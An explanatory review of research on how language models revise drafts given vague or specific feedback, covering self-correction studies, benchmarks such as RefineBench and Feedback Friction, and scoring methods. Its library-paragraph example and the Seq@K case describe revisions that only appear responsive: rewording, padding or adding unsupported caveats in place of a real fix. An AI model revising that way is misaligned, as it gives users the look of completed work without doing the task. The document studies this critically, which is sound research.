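# How reliably language models revise text when the feedback is vague

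## What vague feedback is and what a model can do with it

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. People use them to write and revise. A person gives the model feedback, meaning a comment on a draft, and the model returns a new version. Either the person or the model may have written the draft. One pass of feedback and revision is a round, and several rounds in a row make an iterative loop.

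Feedback is vague when the model has to work out whether anything is wrong, where, and what a good fix would be, as with "make this better". In specific feedback, the editor identifies the fault and where it is, and often the change wanted. If an editor writes "the second paragraph has the flood in 1987, it was 1978", the model only has to make the change. A critique is a written assessment of a draft's faults, by a person or a model, and it can be vague too.

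### Self-correction, with and without outside help

When a model revises its own earlier output, researchers call it self-correction, or self-refinement if the aim is to improve quality rather than fix an error. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into three stages. A model writes an initial response, a model (sometimes with the help of tools) produces feedback on it, and a model then writes a refined response using that feedback. Some methods skip the feedback stage.

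Self-correction is intrinsic when the model revises without outside information such as test results, web searches, human comments or a known answer. Otherwise it is externally informed. If a program fails a test and the model then fixes it, the test revealed the fault. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) that this kind of improvement does not necessarily show that a model can recognize its own mistakes. Some early experiments drew the feedback from the correct answer, which Kamoi and colleagues reject as unrealistic because the correct answer isn't available in real use.

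When a human types "make this better", the feedback comes from outside the model, but it carries so little information that the revision is practically intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises without outside feedback. The comment conveys little more than that the draft may have a fault, and researchers' prompts differ even on that. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, told their models "This idea can be better. Improve it," which gave them no easy way to leave a good draft alone. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *REFINEBENCH*, allowed the model to stop if it found nothing left to refine.

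### Degrees of vagueness

It helps to have a rough scale, from feedback with nothing in it to feedback that does most of the work:

- No content. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues tested research agents, which are models that search the web and write reports with citations. One of their prompts was simply "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."
- A general aim, such as "improve clarity".
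- A named criterion. Lee and colleagues give the model the requirements its last draft failed, in the form "The response should accurately...". This is guided refinement.
- A named place: "the third paragraph doesn't work".
- A stated fix: "cut the third paragraph to two sentences".

The scale isn't strictly ordered, because a reader can point to a passage without saying what is wrong with it, or name a fault without saying where it is ("one of your dates is wrong").

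Researchers use "vague" and "specific" for different points on the scale above. Javaji and colleagues classify "Make this idea more practical and feasible" as specific steering, but on this scale it is only a general aim, much vaguer than a list of failed requirements. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave research agents two or three themes to investigate more deeply and the kinds of evidence to look for, but deliberately did not restate the criteria the report had failed. This feedback falls somewhere between an aim and a criterion. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used requests ranging from "polish this paragraph" to addressing the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise. These requests set the model quite different tasks, though none of them identifies a fault.

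The studies also differ in what the model is given besides the feedback. In the Javaji experiments, the model was given its last output and the instruction, but not the original task. Chen and colleagues' agents were given the question and all the earlier drafts and feedback. So we can't apply a finding about "vague feedback" from one study to another without first comparing the actual prompts.

### How people actually ask

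Requests for revision are common. Lee and colleagues examined WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. About 10% of 159,134 queries (roughly 16,300) asked for some form of refinement. The count covers only English, and it is approximate because a small language model labelled the queries. The labelling prompt separated requests with no hint of what to change from requests with at least one, but Lee and colleagues report only the total and not the split, which would be the most useful figure here.

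Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations turn by turn and found feedback in more than half of the user turns late in a conversation. Their definition includes rephrased questions, requests for missing information, and praise.

A small hand count gives the best hint of how specific users' feedback is. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found 101 pieces of feedback in 223 conversations. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37, asked for clarification in 24, and responded positively in 9. In the other 31 they pointed out an error, and 13 of those gave no information about how to fix it. One of the researchers did the counting, and the categories don't exactly match the scale above, since a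 rephrased request can be very precise. Still, it is clearly not rare for users to point out an error without explaining how to fix it.

Feedback in other studies ranges from very vague to very specific. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) often resorted to "Improve the flow" or "Fix the vocabulary", and several had trouble putting the problem into words at all. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) includes a user who repeated a request with only the word "Best" added. But a student in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) wanted the whole essay kept and the word count cut "by around 300 words". Some datasets deliberately exclude the vaguest requests. The labelling rules in *Edit Recommendation* (2026) count "try again" as a revision request only if the user also says what to change. Data like that would therefore underestimate the share of vague requests.

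### One paragraph, five revisions

Here is an invented paragraph with a real fault.

> In September the town library moved its weekday closing time from six o'clock to nine. Loans that autumn were 18 per cent higher than in the autumn before. The longer hours caused the rise.

Two things happened at about the same time, and the writer gives no reason to connect them. Suppose the model also has the writer's notes, which include hourly loan counts. They show that loans before six o'clock were level with the year before and the whole rise came between six and nine. A colleague reads the paragraph and comments, "this section is not convincing."

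The model can repair the argument:

> Loans that autumn were 18 per cent higher than in the autumn before. The longer hours caused the rise, which came entirely between six and nine, when the library used to be shut.

It can delete the claim, so that the paragraph stops after "the autumn before". It can add caveats:

> The longer hours may have contributed to the rise, but the figures alone do not establish a cause.

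It can reword:

> Since September the library has stayed open until nine on weekdays instead of six. Autumn loans rose 18 per cent year on year because of the later closing time.

Or it can pad:

> Opening hours determine who can use a library. Parents, students and shift workers all stand to gain from evening visits, so it is no surprise that the longer hours caused the rise.

Only the repair supplies the missing link between the hours and the loans. However, the colleague didn't say what a revision had to achieve, so any visible change can pass for an answer. The reworded version, for example, changes every sentence. The deletion removes the sentence that bothered the colleague, along with the point of the paragraph, which was to report whether the new hours worked. The caveats sound careful, but they raise a doubt that the notes already largely settle. The padded version is longer and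 looks like an argument. It mentions people who might plausibly borrow books in the evening but gives no evidence that they did.

Models can revise a response without fixing the problem, even when the feedback is clear. In one case from *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models under repeated feedback, the model was told it should have declined to answer an off-topic question. Each new attempt still argued that AI does not make painting irrelevant and changed only the recommended side job, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. All five attempts failed the same criterion.

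Sometimes, though, the model should delete the claim or add a caveat, and which one is right depends on what the writer knows. If the notes didn't include the hourly counts, the model couldn't repair the paragraph without inventing evidence. If the counts showed that the whole rise came before six o'clock, the causal claim would probably be false and the model should delete it. If the notes mentioned that the library also bought two thousand new books in September, the reader would need a caveat about that purchase.

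Liao and colleagues define this distinction in a way that others can apply. A grounded limitation is a condition, weakness or unfavourable result that appears in the material the writer had. An ungrounded qualification is a caveat or doubt without support in that material. The new books are a grounded limitation, while "other factors" is an ungrounded qualification. They acknowledge that a doubt can be absent from the material and still be scientifically fair. To judge that, they had to check rewrites against the full papers.

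Their main rewriting set-up also shows how an experiment can keep a model from choosing the best option. They gave the model one paragraph and a sentence on where it appeared in the paper. When they compared different requests, the prompts also forbade new results, numbers and citations. The model therefore couldn't make a repair like the one with the hourly counts unless the paragraph already contained the support. A research agent that can search the web has more options.

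### How researchers score a revision

When a task has a known answer, researchers can easily score a revision by running tests on the code, or comparing the answer with the key, before and after the change. Overall accuracy can hide changes in both directions, so it is useful to measure the share of answers that go from wrong to correct and the share that go from correct to wrong. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and made 13.25% wrong. Its accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, although about a quarter of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

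There is no answer key for a paragraph about a library, so evaluators usually use a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, which a judge, normally another model, applies to each draft. Lee and colleagues compute two scores from the checklist. One is the percentage of requirements met, and the other gives credit only if the draft meets all of them, so a draft that meets nine out of ten scores 90 on the first and zero on the second. Both scores depend on which requirements are on the list. A draft that deletes the library claim gets full marks if the only requirement is "makes no unsupported claim", but fails if the checklist also includes "explains whether the longer hours raised borrowing".

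A checklist also lets researchers ask what a revision fixed and what it damaged. Chen and colleagues score each requirement as absent, partly covered or fully covered, and define two rates:

- Incorporation rate: of the changes the feedback requested, the share that the revision carries out.
- Break rate: of the requirements the earlier draft met fully or partly, the share that the revision meets less well.

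Suppose a report meets 12 of 20 requirements, and the feedback asks for two of the missing eight. The model adds both and happens to satisfy another of the missing requirements, but it loses three that the draft had met. The incorporation rate is 2 out of 2, or 100%, and the break rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%. The report still meets only 12 requirements, even though the model did everything the reader asked.

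Sabharwal and colleagues also report an "incorporation rate", but they divide by every requirement the earlier draft failed, whether or not the feedback addressed it. In the example, that gives 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. This is one reason their agents' rate is roughly 35 to 40% after a round of feedback, while the agents in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* carry out more than 90% of requested edits. Sabharwal and colleagues also report a net gain, which is the number of requirements the revision newly meets minus the number it no longer meets. In the example, the net gain is zero.

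When researchers have no answer key or checklist, they can ask a judge which version is better. Such preference judgements suit qualities that are hard to itemize, but they depend heavily on what the judge is shown. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people would prefer, to compare chatbots' replies before and after a user's complaint. For the same pairs of replies in one collection of conversations, the later reply won 58% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint and 25% when it was given only the original request.

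A bare preference also doesn't show why a revision lost. The annotation guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) therefore distinguish between revisions that ignore the feedback, revisions that carry out only half of it, and revisions that fix the complaint but break something else. Results also depend on who judges the revisions. In Liao and colleagues' work, AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that a small group of human readers found harder to read.

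## How much the wording of the feedback matters

More specific feedback usually leads to better revisions, but the benefit varies widely. In some experiments, revisions work only when the feedback is specific, while in others a model does almost as well after a vague comment. The benefit depends in large part on how hard the fault is to find and whether the reviewer has already found it.

### Self-Refine

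Several later studies measure themselves against a method from 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model criticise and revise its own drafts, with no extra training. The method runs in a loop:

1. The model receives a task and writes a first draft.
2. The same model receives the task and its latest draft, and writes feedback on the draft.
3. The loop stops if the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score, or after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments).
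4. Otherwise the model receives the task again, along with every earlier draft and all the feedback so far. It writes a new draft and returns to step 2.

The feedback in step 2 had to be "actionable" and "specific". Actionable feedback contains a concrete action that would probably improve the output, and specific feedback identifies the phrases to change. In one example, a program uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. The model's feedback was that the loop made the code slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. This feedback is specific because it identifies the loop, and actionable because it supplies the formula, which is most of the revision.

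Madaan and colleagues got such feedback by using few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples for the model to imitate. The feedback prompt included sample drafts with good feedback, and the revision prompt also included the improved versions.

"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" tested its method with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. That average mixes different measures. For code optimization, the score is the percentage of programs the model sped up. For dialogue, it is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred one version to the other. GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of these comparisons and its first replies won 25.4%. This counts as a gain of 49.2 points, although 74.6% is only 24.6 points above an even split.

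In mathematics the gains were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points for the three models. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was "everything looks good", so it rarely had anything to revise. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. So even vague feedback can be useful if it supplies information the model couldn't work out itself, in this case that there was a mistake.

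### Specific, generic and no feedback

Madaan and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the feedback mattered. They compared the normal method with one version in which the model wrote only generic feedback and another in which it revised repeatedly with no feedback. For code, "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop" counts as specific feedback and "Improve the efficiency of the code" as generic.

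| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Code optimization | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Acronym generation | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The order is the same in every row, but the gaps are very different. ChatGPT's first drafts scored 23.9 on code optimization, so specific feedback added 3.6 points and generic feedback added 2.1, more than half as much. This isn't very surprising, since a model trained on a lot of code will probably look for slow loops even when the feedback, "improve the efficiency", only repeats the task. With acronyms, the model can replace the first one entirely, so exactly what was wrong with it may not matter much.

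Sentiment reversal means rewriting a text so that, for example, a negative review becomes positive. The model has to find the phrases that still carry the old sentiment, and specific feedback can point to them. That would explain the 12-point gap between specific and generic feedback. The score of zero may exaggerate the rest of the difference, though, because judges scored this task by preference. A model that returned its draft almost unchanged would win no comparisons, even if the draft was passable.

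The exact gaps probably don't carry over to current models, which are far more capable than ChatGPT was in 2023. The few-shot prompts also included examples of useful feedback, which a user who types "make this better" doesn't provide. GPT-4 did part of the scoring, and Madaan and colleagues report that its preferences had an 82% correlation with human preferences for sentiment reversal but 68% for acronyms, where the gap between specific and generic feedback was only 2.4 points.

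### Telling a model more or less about the same fault

Another problem with the Self-Refine comparison is that it changes both the critic's diagnosis and the wording of its feedback, since a model that writes "improve the efficiency" may not have identified the slow loop. To separate the two, researchers need to know the fault in advance and vary only how much of it the feedback reveals.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tests the effect of feedback wording with planted faults. The researchers took a strong model's answers to hard coding, maths and logic questions and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each one slightly, for example by swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail or reversing a condition. They then asked two models to improve the damaged answers, with four levels of help. The table shows how often each model fixed the fault.

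| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a small model) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the fault | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there was a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Detailed feedback helped Qwen, the small model, by many more percentage points than Gemini, but Gemini had far fewer faults left to fix. Full instructions eliminated about 68% of the faults Gemini missed without feedback and 62% of those Qwen missed. Saying only that something was wrong eliminated about a quarter of them for Gemini and a fifth for Qwen. A stronger model needs specific feedback less often, but the detail seems to help it about as much when it does miss a fault.

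Feedback also changed the kinds of revisions the models made. In the cases where Gemini fixed the fault only with feedback, the feedback shifted its changes away from tone, length and formatting and towards facts, completeness and logic.

Planted faults are small and definite, so they are easier to fix and to check than most weaknesses in real prose. The researchers also tested the models on real complaints from users' conversations. Gemini dealt with the complaint 89% of the time when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't, while Qwen did so 53% and 26% of the time. These figures are much less certain because the model that judged the fixes agreed well with human annotators on the planted faults (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24).

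An older experiment found that models revised almost as well when the feedback left out detail. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, had GPT-4 write 551 flawed answers, each with a note explaining the flaw. ChatGPT then turned each note into a detailed critique and a coarse one. Three models revised the answers using each critique, and ChatGPT scored from 1 to 5 how well the revisions satisfied the critique.

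The models apparently filled in nearly all the detail that the coarse critique left out. Revisions from the detailed critique and from the coarse one were both scored against the detailed critique, so a model that couldn't fill in the missing detail should have scored lower with the coarse one. The scores with the detailed and coarse critiques were 4.86 and 4.77 for one fine-tuned version of the open model Falcon-40B, 4.90 and 4.89 for another, and 4.99 and 4.94 for ChatGPT.

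There are several reasons not to conclude that detail is unnecessary:

- With every score so close to 5, the test had little room to show a difference.
- GPT-4 created the flaws on request, so they may have been unusually obvious.
- ChatGPT wrote the critiques, produced one set of revisions and scored all of them.
- The coarse critique still conveyed the gist of the flaw, so it is closer to "what the problem was" in the table above than to a bare "make this better".

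Jin and colleagues also asked the same three models to write critiques of the flawed answers, and ChatGPT scored how well the critiques covered the known flaw. The scores were 3.0, 3.2 and 3.7 out of 5. So the models were good at acting on a critique, even a sketchy one, but much worse at writing one.

### When the model writes its own critique

When feedback is vague, the model could first write its own detailed critique and then revise the text based on that, as in Self-Refine. This would solve the problem if the critique were good enough.

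Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a critique helps a model improve an answer. They trained models of several sizes at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a text, criticise summaries and revise them. In direct refinement, the model revised the first answer without a critique. In conditional refinement, it also received a critique of that answer. For instance, a summary of a story set in a "medieval kingdom" missed that the kingdom was in the game Minecraft. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game, and the revision added it.

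Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the researchers sampled several critiques and used the one the model rated most helpful. An ordinary self-written critique gave no clear advantage over a plain request for a better answer. Selecting a critique also takes extra computation, and when the researchers used that computation to generate eight revisions without critiques and kept the best, the results were as good or possibly better. The smallest models gained little or nothing from revising, with or without a critique. They did especially badly with critiques when they had to submit the revision and couldn't keep the original. The results are noisy, and the models are from 2022.

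One possible remedy is to narrow the critic's job. Nathani, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MAF*, argue that a critic looking for every kind of error at once will write vague feedback. They gave each error type, such as a missing step or a redundant one, its own prompt or software tool. On school maths problems with irrelevant details added, ChatGPT scored 72.0% at first, 76.0% with Self-Refine and 77.8% with the separate critics. On ordinary school maths, it scored slightly higher with Self-Refine (74.6%) than with the separate critics (73.2%).

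The largest difference came on DROP, a test of questions about a passage. Self-Refine cut ChatGPT's score there from 70.7% to 45.5%, while the separate critics cut it only to 67.9%. The critics' more specific feedback may not explain this gap, because Self-Refine ran for four rounds and the critics for two, which gave Self-Refine more chances to change correct answers to wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the loop as soon as an answer was correct, both methods scored about 73%.

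*Seq@K* gives better evidence about what makes a critique useful. In one part of the study, five recent models answered questions that required specialist knowledge, and a grader marked the answers against a list of requirements. The researchers measured how many of the requirements that the first answer failed were met in the best later attempt:

- 36.5% when the model simply tried again from scratch
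- 34.4% when it learned only that its answer had failed
- 36.8% when it received a critique from a model that hadn't seen the requirements
- 73.8% when it received a critique from a model that had

The critique written without the requirements was no more useful than a fresh try. Confident, detailed feedback is of little use if the critic doesn't know what the answer lacks. The last figure has a caveat, because an informed critic passes on part of the mark scheme, an advantage that guided refinement also relies on.

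In coding, by contrast, the share of problems that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in five attempts was 17 to 26 points higher when the researchers told it after each failure that its code hadn't passed the hidden tests than when the five attempts were independent. Sonnet could apparently work out why its code had failed. The same message changed the scores of two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, by at most 3.3 points. So vague feedback can be enough, but only if the model can find the fault once it looks for it.

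### When extra detail does harm

A comment can be specific and still short. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, tested whether extra explanation helps a model revise a translation. An evaluator model gave each translation a score and a comment. Another model then rewrote the comment in short and long versions that kept the same score, main issue and recommendation. In one example, the short version identified two mistranslated phrases and asked for a correction. The long version also discussed which parts were right and why the score was fair.

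The short comments led to better translations than the long ones for all seven models in all six language directions. Scores on an automatic quality scale, multiplied by 100, averaged 83.30 with short comments and 80.67 with long ones. Both averages were below that of the original translations, which was 83.46 over the full set of sentences. On a smaller sample, the models improved their translations by 0.39 points when asked for a second version with no feedback.

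Part of the gap between short and long comments may be an artefact of how the comments were rewritten. Even when the rewriting model kept a comment almost word for word, the translations scored 1.87 points lower than with the original comment, so rewriting itself seems to lower scores. When the evaluators wrote short or long comments directly, the gap was 1.15 points, though with a different mix of models and languages. No human judged the translations. Short comments probably do have an advantage, but a smaller one than the main result suggests.

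Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may point the model to more places to change, but they didn't test this. That explanation would fit the pattern across models. With the best critic for each language direction, chosen after the results were known, the weakest translator's score rose from 79.26 to 80.53, while the strongest's fell from 85.60 to 84.06. A good translation has few real faults, so each additional change is more likely to alter something that was already right.

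### Why clear feedback still isn't enough

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models eventually fix nearly all their mistakes when the feedback is clear and correct, as they should if vagueness is the only obstacle. It used nine sets of questions with known answers, including competition maths, science, general knowledge and long multiplication. A model attempted each question and, if it was wrong, received feedback and tried again, up to ten attempts in all. It could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. Correct answers were final, so the scores couldn't fall.

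The researchers used three kinds of feedback. The simplest was "The answer is wrong!" In the second, the model being tested was given the correct answer, and the worked solution if there was one, and explained its own mistake. In the third, a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the explanation from the same information. A filter removed the final answer from the feedback so that the model being tested couldn't copy it.

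Better feedback made a large difference. To save money, the researchers compared all three kinds of feedback only on Llama models. On AIME 2024, a maths competition for school students, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 points in the same comparison. AIME has only 30 problems, so these gains are 8 and 10 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gains for the three Llama models ranged from 6.6 to 13.1 points.

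But even with the best feedback, every model stopped short of the score it would have reached by acting on all of it. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. The best models ended 15 to 25% below that score on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. On a made-up form of multiplication that followed base-16 rules, no model scored above 20%.

The problem is clearest in the multiple-choice questions, where the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Each question had four options, so a model that never repeated a wrong answer would need at most four attempts, even if it learned only that each answer was wrong.

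Jiang and colleagues then looked at the questions that Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, still got wrong after ten attempts. A language model sorted the failures by cause, and its labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time in a sample. In 62.8% to 100% of the failures, depending on the test, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude didn't use it properly. Most of the other failures involved poor feedback.

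Madaan and colleagues found that bad feedback caused most of the failures they examined in Self-Refine, where the model wrote its own feedback without knowing the answer. Of 35 failures in code and maths, 33% came from feedback that put the error in the wrong place, 61% from feedback that recommended the wrong fix, and only 6% from the model mishandling good feedback. This is compatible with the result from Jiang and colleagues, who removed most of the bad feedback, so the failures that remained came mainly from the model's difficulty in using good feedback.

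Making the model's answers more random with each attempt barely reduced that difficulty. It helped more when the model also generated 25 answers at a time and repeats of earlier attempts were discarded, but the scores still fell short of the target.

They also tested four possible explanations:

- Overconfidence. The probability the model assigned to the words of its first answer didn't predict whether it would later correct the answer.
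- Familiarity. Models weren't consistently worse at correcting answers about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.
- Complexity. Questions that needed more reasoning steps weren't noticeably more likely to stay wrong.
- A few impossible questions. Different models got stuck on different questions, with little overlap.

None of them explained the results, and the cause is still unknown. The study also used only tasks with a single correct answer, so it doesn't directly measure how well models use feedback on an essay.

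Newer models do better on some tasks. In one *Seq@K* test, seven models followed complicated instructions, and the feedback after each attempt listed the requirements they had failed. They met every requirement on 40 to 67% of tasks at the first attempt and on 93 to 100% within five. But on the specialist questions, the best model reached only 50% within five attempts, even with critiques based on the grading requirements.

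The same study looked more closely at 842 revisions across instruction-following, specialist questions and coding, all made in response to fairly specific feedback. A model labelled 44% of the revisions as addressing all the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. In coding, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the code that had just failed, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never repeated their failed code. Many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because the model broke a requirement that its previous attempt had met.

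## Finding the fault when the feedback does not name it

To improve a draft, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate it and fix it. A request like "make this better" leaves all three steps to the model, while "this section is not convincing" indicates only that there is a problem and roughly where it is.

### Noticing, locating and fixing

A model can manage one of these steps and fail at another. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3.5. In a school maths problem, a woman has invited 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 counted the absences twice, by subtracting four friends and then multiplying by 0.75, and answered $18. When told to find the problems in its answer, it wrongly identified the figure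 of 0.75 bags per guest as the error, though that figure came straight from the question. It then redid the calculation and got the right answer, $24.

Models seem to have trouble finding a fault more often than fixing it. Tyen and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), found that models could repair a reasoning error if they knew where it was but couldn't find it themselves.

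A failed revision doesn't prove that the model missed the fault, because the model may have found it and failed to fix it. *CCTU* (2026) tested how well models use software tools under complicated constraints and gave them detailed feedback whenever they broke one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, no other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%.

### The case against self-correction in 2023

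Huang and colleagues were responding to early claims that models could correct their own reasoning. They asked why a model that can correct its answer without help doesn't give the right answer in the first place.

Some of the earlier gains depended on access to the correct answers. Researchers had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model kept its right answers and retried only the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure, then removed the answer key so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep each answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with up to two rounds of revision in the last two columns.

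| Test and model | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| School maths, GPT-4 | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| Common sense, GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| Common sense, GPT-4 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

A stopping rule like this can make guessing look like self-correction, because it uses the answer key to identify wrong answers so the model doesn't have to. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a model that picked at random among the options it hadn't tried would correct half of its wrong answers within two more tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

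Without the answer key, accuracy on these two tests fell for all four models. The researchers tried three different prompts on two of the models, including the neutral "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect", and none of them improved accuracy. They concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suggest that GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed on the common-sense questions because the wrong options often look relevant, and a request to review the answer may push the model towards one of them. If so, even a vague request can act as a hint that the answer is wrong.

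Huang and colleagues had a second objection, which also matters for later experiments. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step asked the model to look for missing ones. In a rerun, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. But when the researchers added to the first prompt that the text must include all the concepts, the first drafts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. The original gain may have come mostly from the feedback step making the task clear.

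This study is about reasoning, and the researchers accept that models may do better where they can assess their own work, such as when judging whether a reply is inappropriate. A recent survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), makes a similar distinction: unaided self-correction is still somewhat useful when the model can check its draft against explicit constraints, but less so in open-ended reasoning. Code efficiency is probably an example of the first kind, because a model that knows speed is the goal has a good idea of what to look for. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), three fairly recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, made their code more efficient over ten rounds of revision on 50 tasks, with most of the improvement in the first three or four rounds.

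Kamoi and colleagues concluded that outside evidence about the fault helped the older models they surveyed, and it still helps newer ones. *RubricRefine* (2026) compares methods for improving code that calls software tools. Seven models averaged 0.64 when they critiqued their code in their own words and 0.74 when they ran it and saw the output or error message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71 and 0.79. One model, Gemma-4-26B, did worse after running its code.

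### RefineBench

Most of the early evidence came from maths, code and short questions. Lee and colleagues built RefineBench to test whether newer models could also improve longer, more open answers. It has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including essay questions from South Korean universities, California bar exam questions, and maths and statistics problems. Maths makes up 32% of the problems, humanities and social science 19%, and law 14%.

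Each problem has a checklist, with 9.9 requirements on average. If the exam didn't come with one, language models drafted it from a reference answer and the researchers revised it by hand. Experts with PhDs judged 96.1% of the requirements in a sample to be appropriate. GPT-4.1 marked the answers against the checklists, and its verdicts matched human ones 90% of the time.

The researchers tested 34 models over five rounds, counting the first answer as round one. They compared guided revision with unguided revision, which a model could end when it saw nothing left to improve. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every requirement.

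| Model | First answer | Round 5, unguided | Round 5, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, scores hardly changed. The largest gain was 2.6 points, and many models' scores fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 18 more problems out of 1,000, but the share of individual requirements it met fell from 72.5% to 71.4%, so it did slightly worse on the other problems.

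With guidance, most of the larger models could fix nearly everything, and Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 81.7% in a single revision. The small Llama model couldn't do this, which suggests it would have struggled even if it had been good at finding its own faults.

GPT-5's guided score is surprisingly low, and the test set-up may partly explain it. GPT-5's first answers were more likely than GPT-4.1's to meet every requirement, but they met a smaller share of individual requirements overall (53.4% versus 67.9%). Missing or incomplete answers could explain this pattern. The researchers limited output to 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a model that reasons at length before answering could reach that limit before it finishes.

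The newest models in the table, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, so the scores are for models more than a year old. There doesn't seem to be a published rerun on 2026 models, which are much stronger. A current model would probably start from a higher score, but it's unclear whether it would gain more from revising without guidance.

### Why the unguided revisions failed

Lee and colleagues ran two further tests to find out whether the models failed to identify the faults or failed to fix them. In one, they kept the unguided procedure but showed the model the whole checklist. The checklist didn't distinguish between the requirements the draft had met and the ones it had failed, so the model still had to compare its answer with the list. These are the scores after five rounds:

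| Model | No checklist | Whole checklist | Failed requirements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

Giving Gemini the requirements added 44.5 points, and telling it which ones it had failed added another 18.9. The pattern for Llama is similar. Even when given the requirements, the models must have missed some failures that they could have fixed.

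Part of that second gain may reflect the judge's preferences, though. GPT-4.1's judgments determined both the score and the guided feedback, so the feedback identified exactly which points this judge had marked as unmet. If GPT-4.1 wrongly marked a requirement as unmet, the guided model received that judgment, while a model with only the checklist had no reason to change that part of its answer.

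In the other test, the researchers told the models about failures on only half of the checklist and left them to work out the rest. The models generally fixed the faults they were told about and continued to struggle with the other half. Readers often give feedback this way, mentioning two problems and hoping the writer will catch similar ones. But a model may reasonably treat a list of requested changes as complete, especially when the prompt's only instruction is to consider "the following feedbacks". So the result doesn't necessarily show that the models looked for the other faults and couldn't find them.

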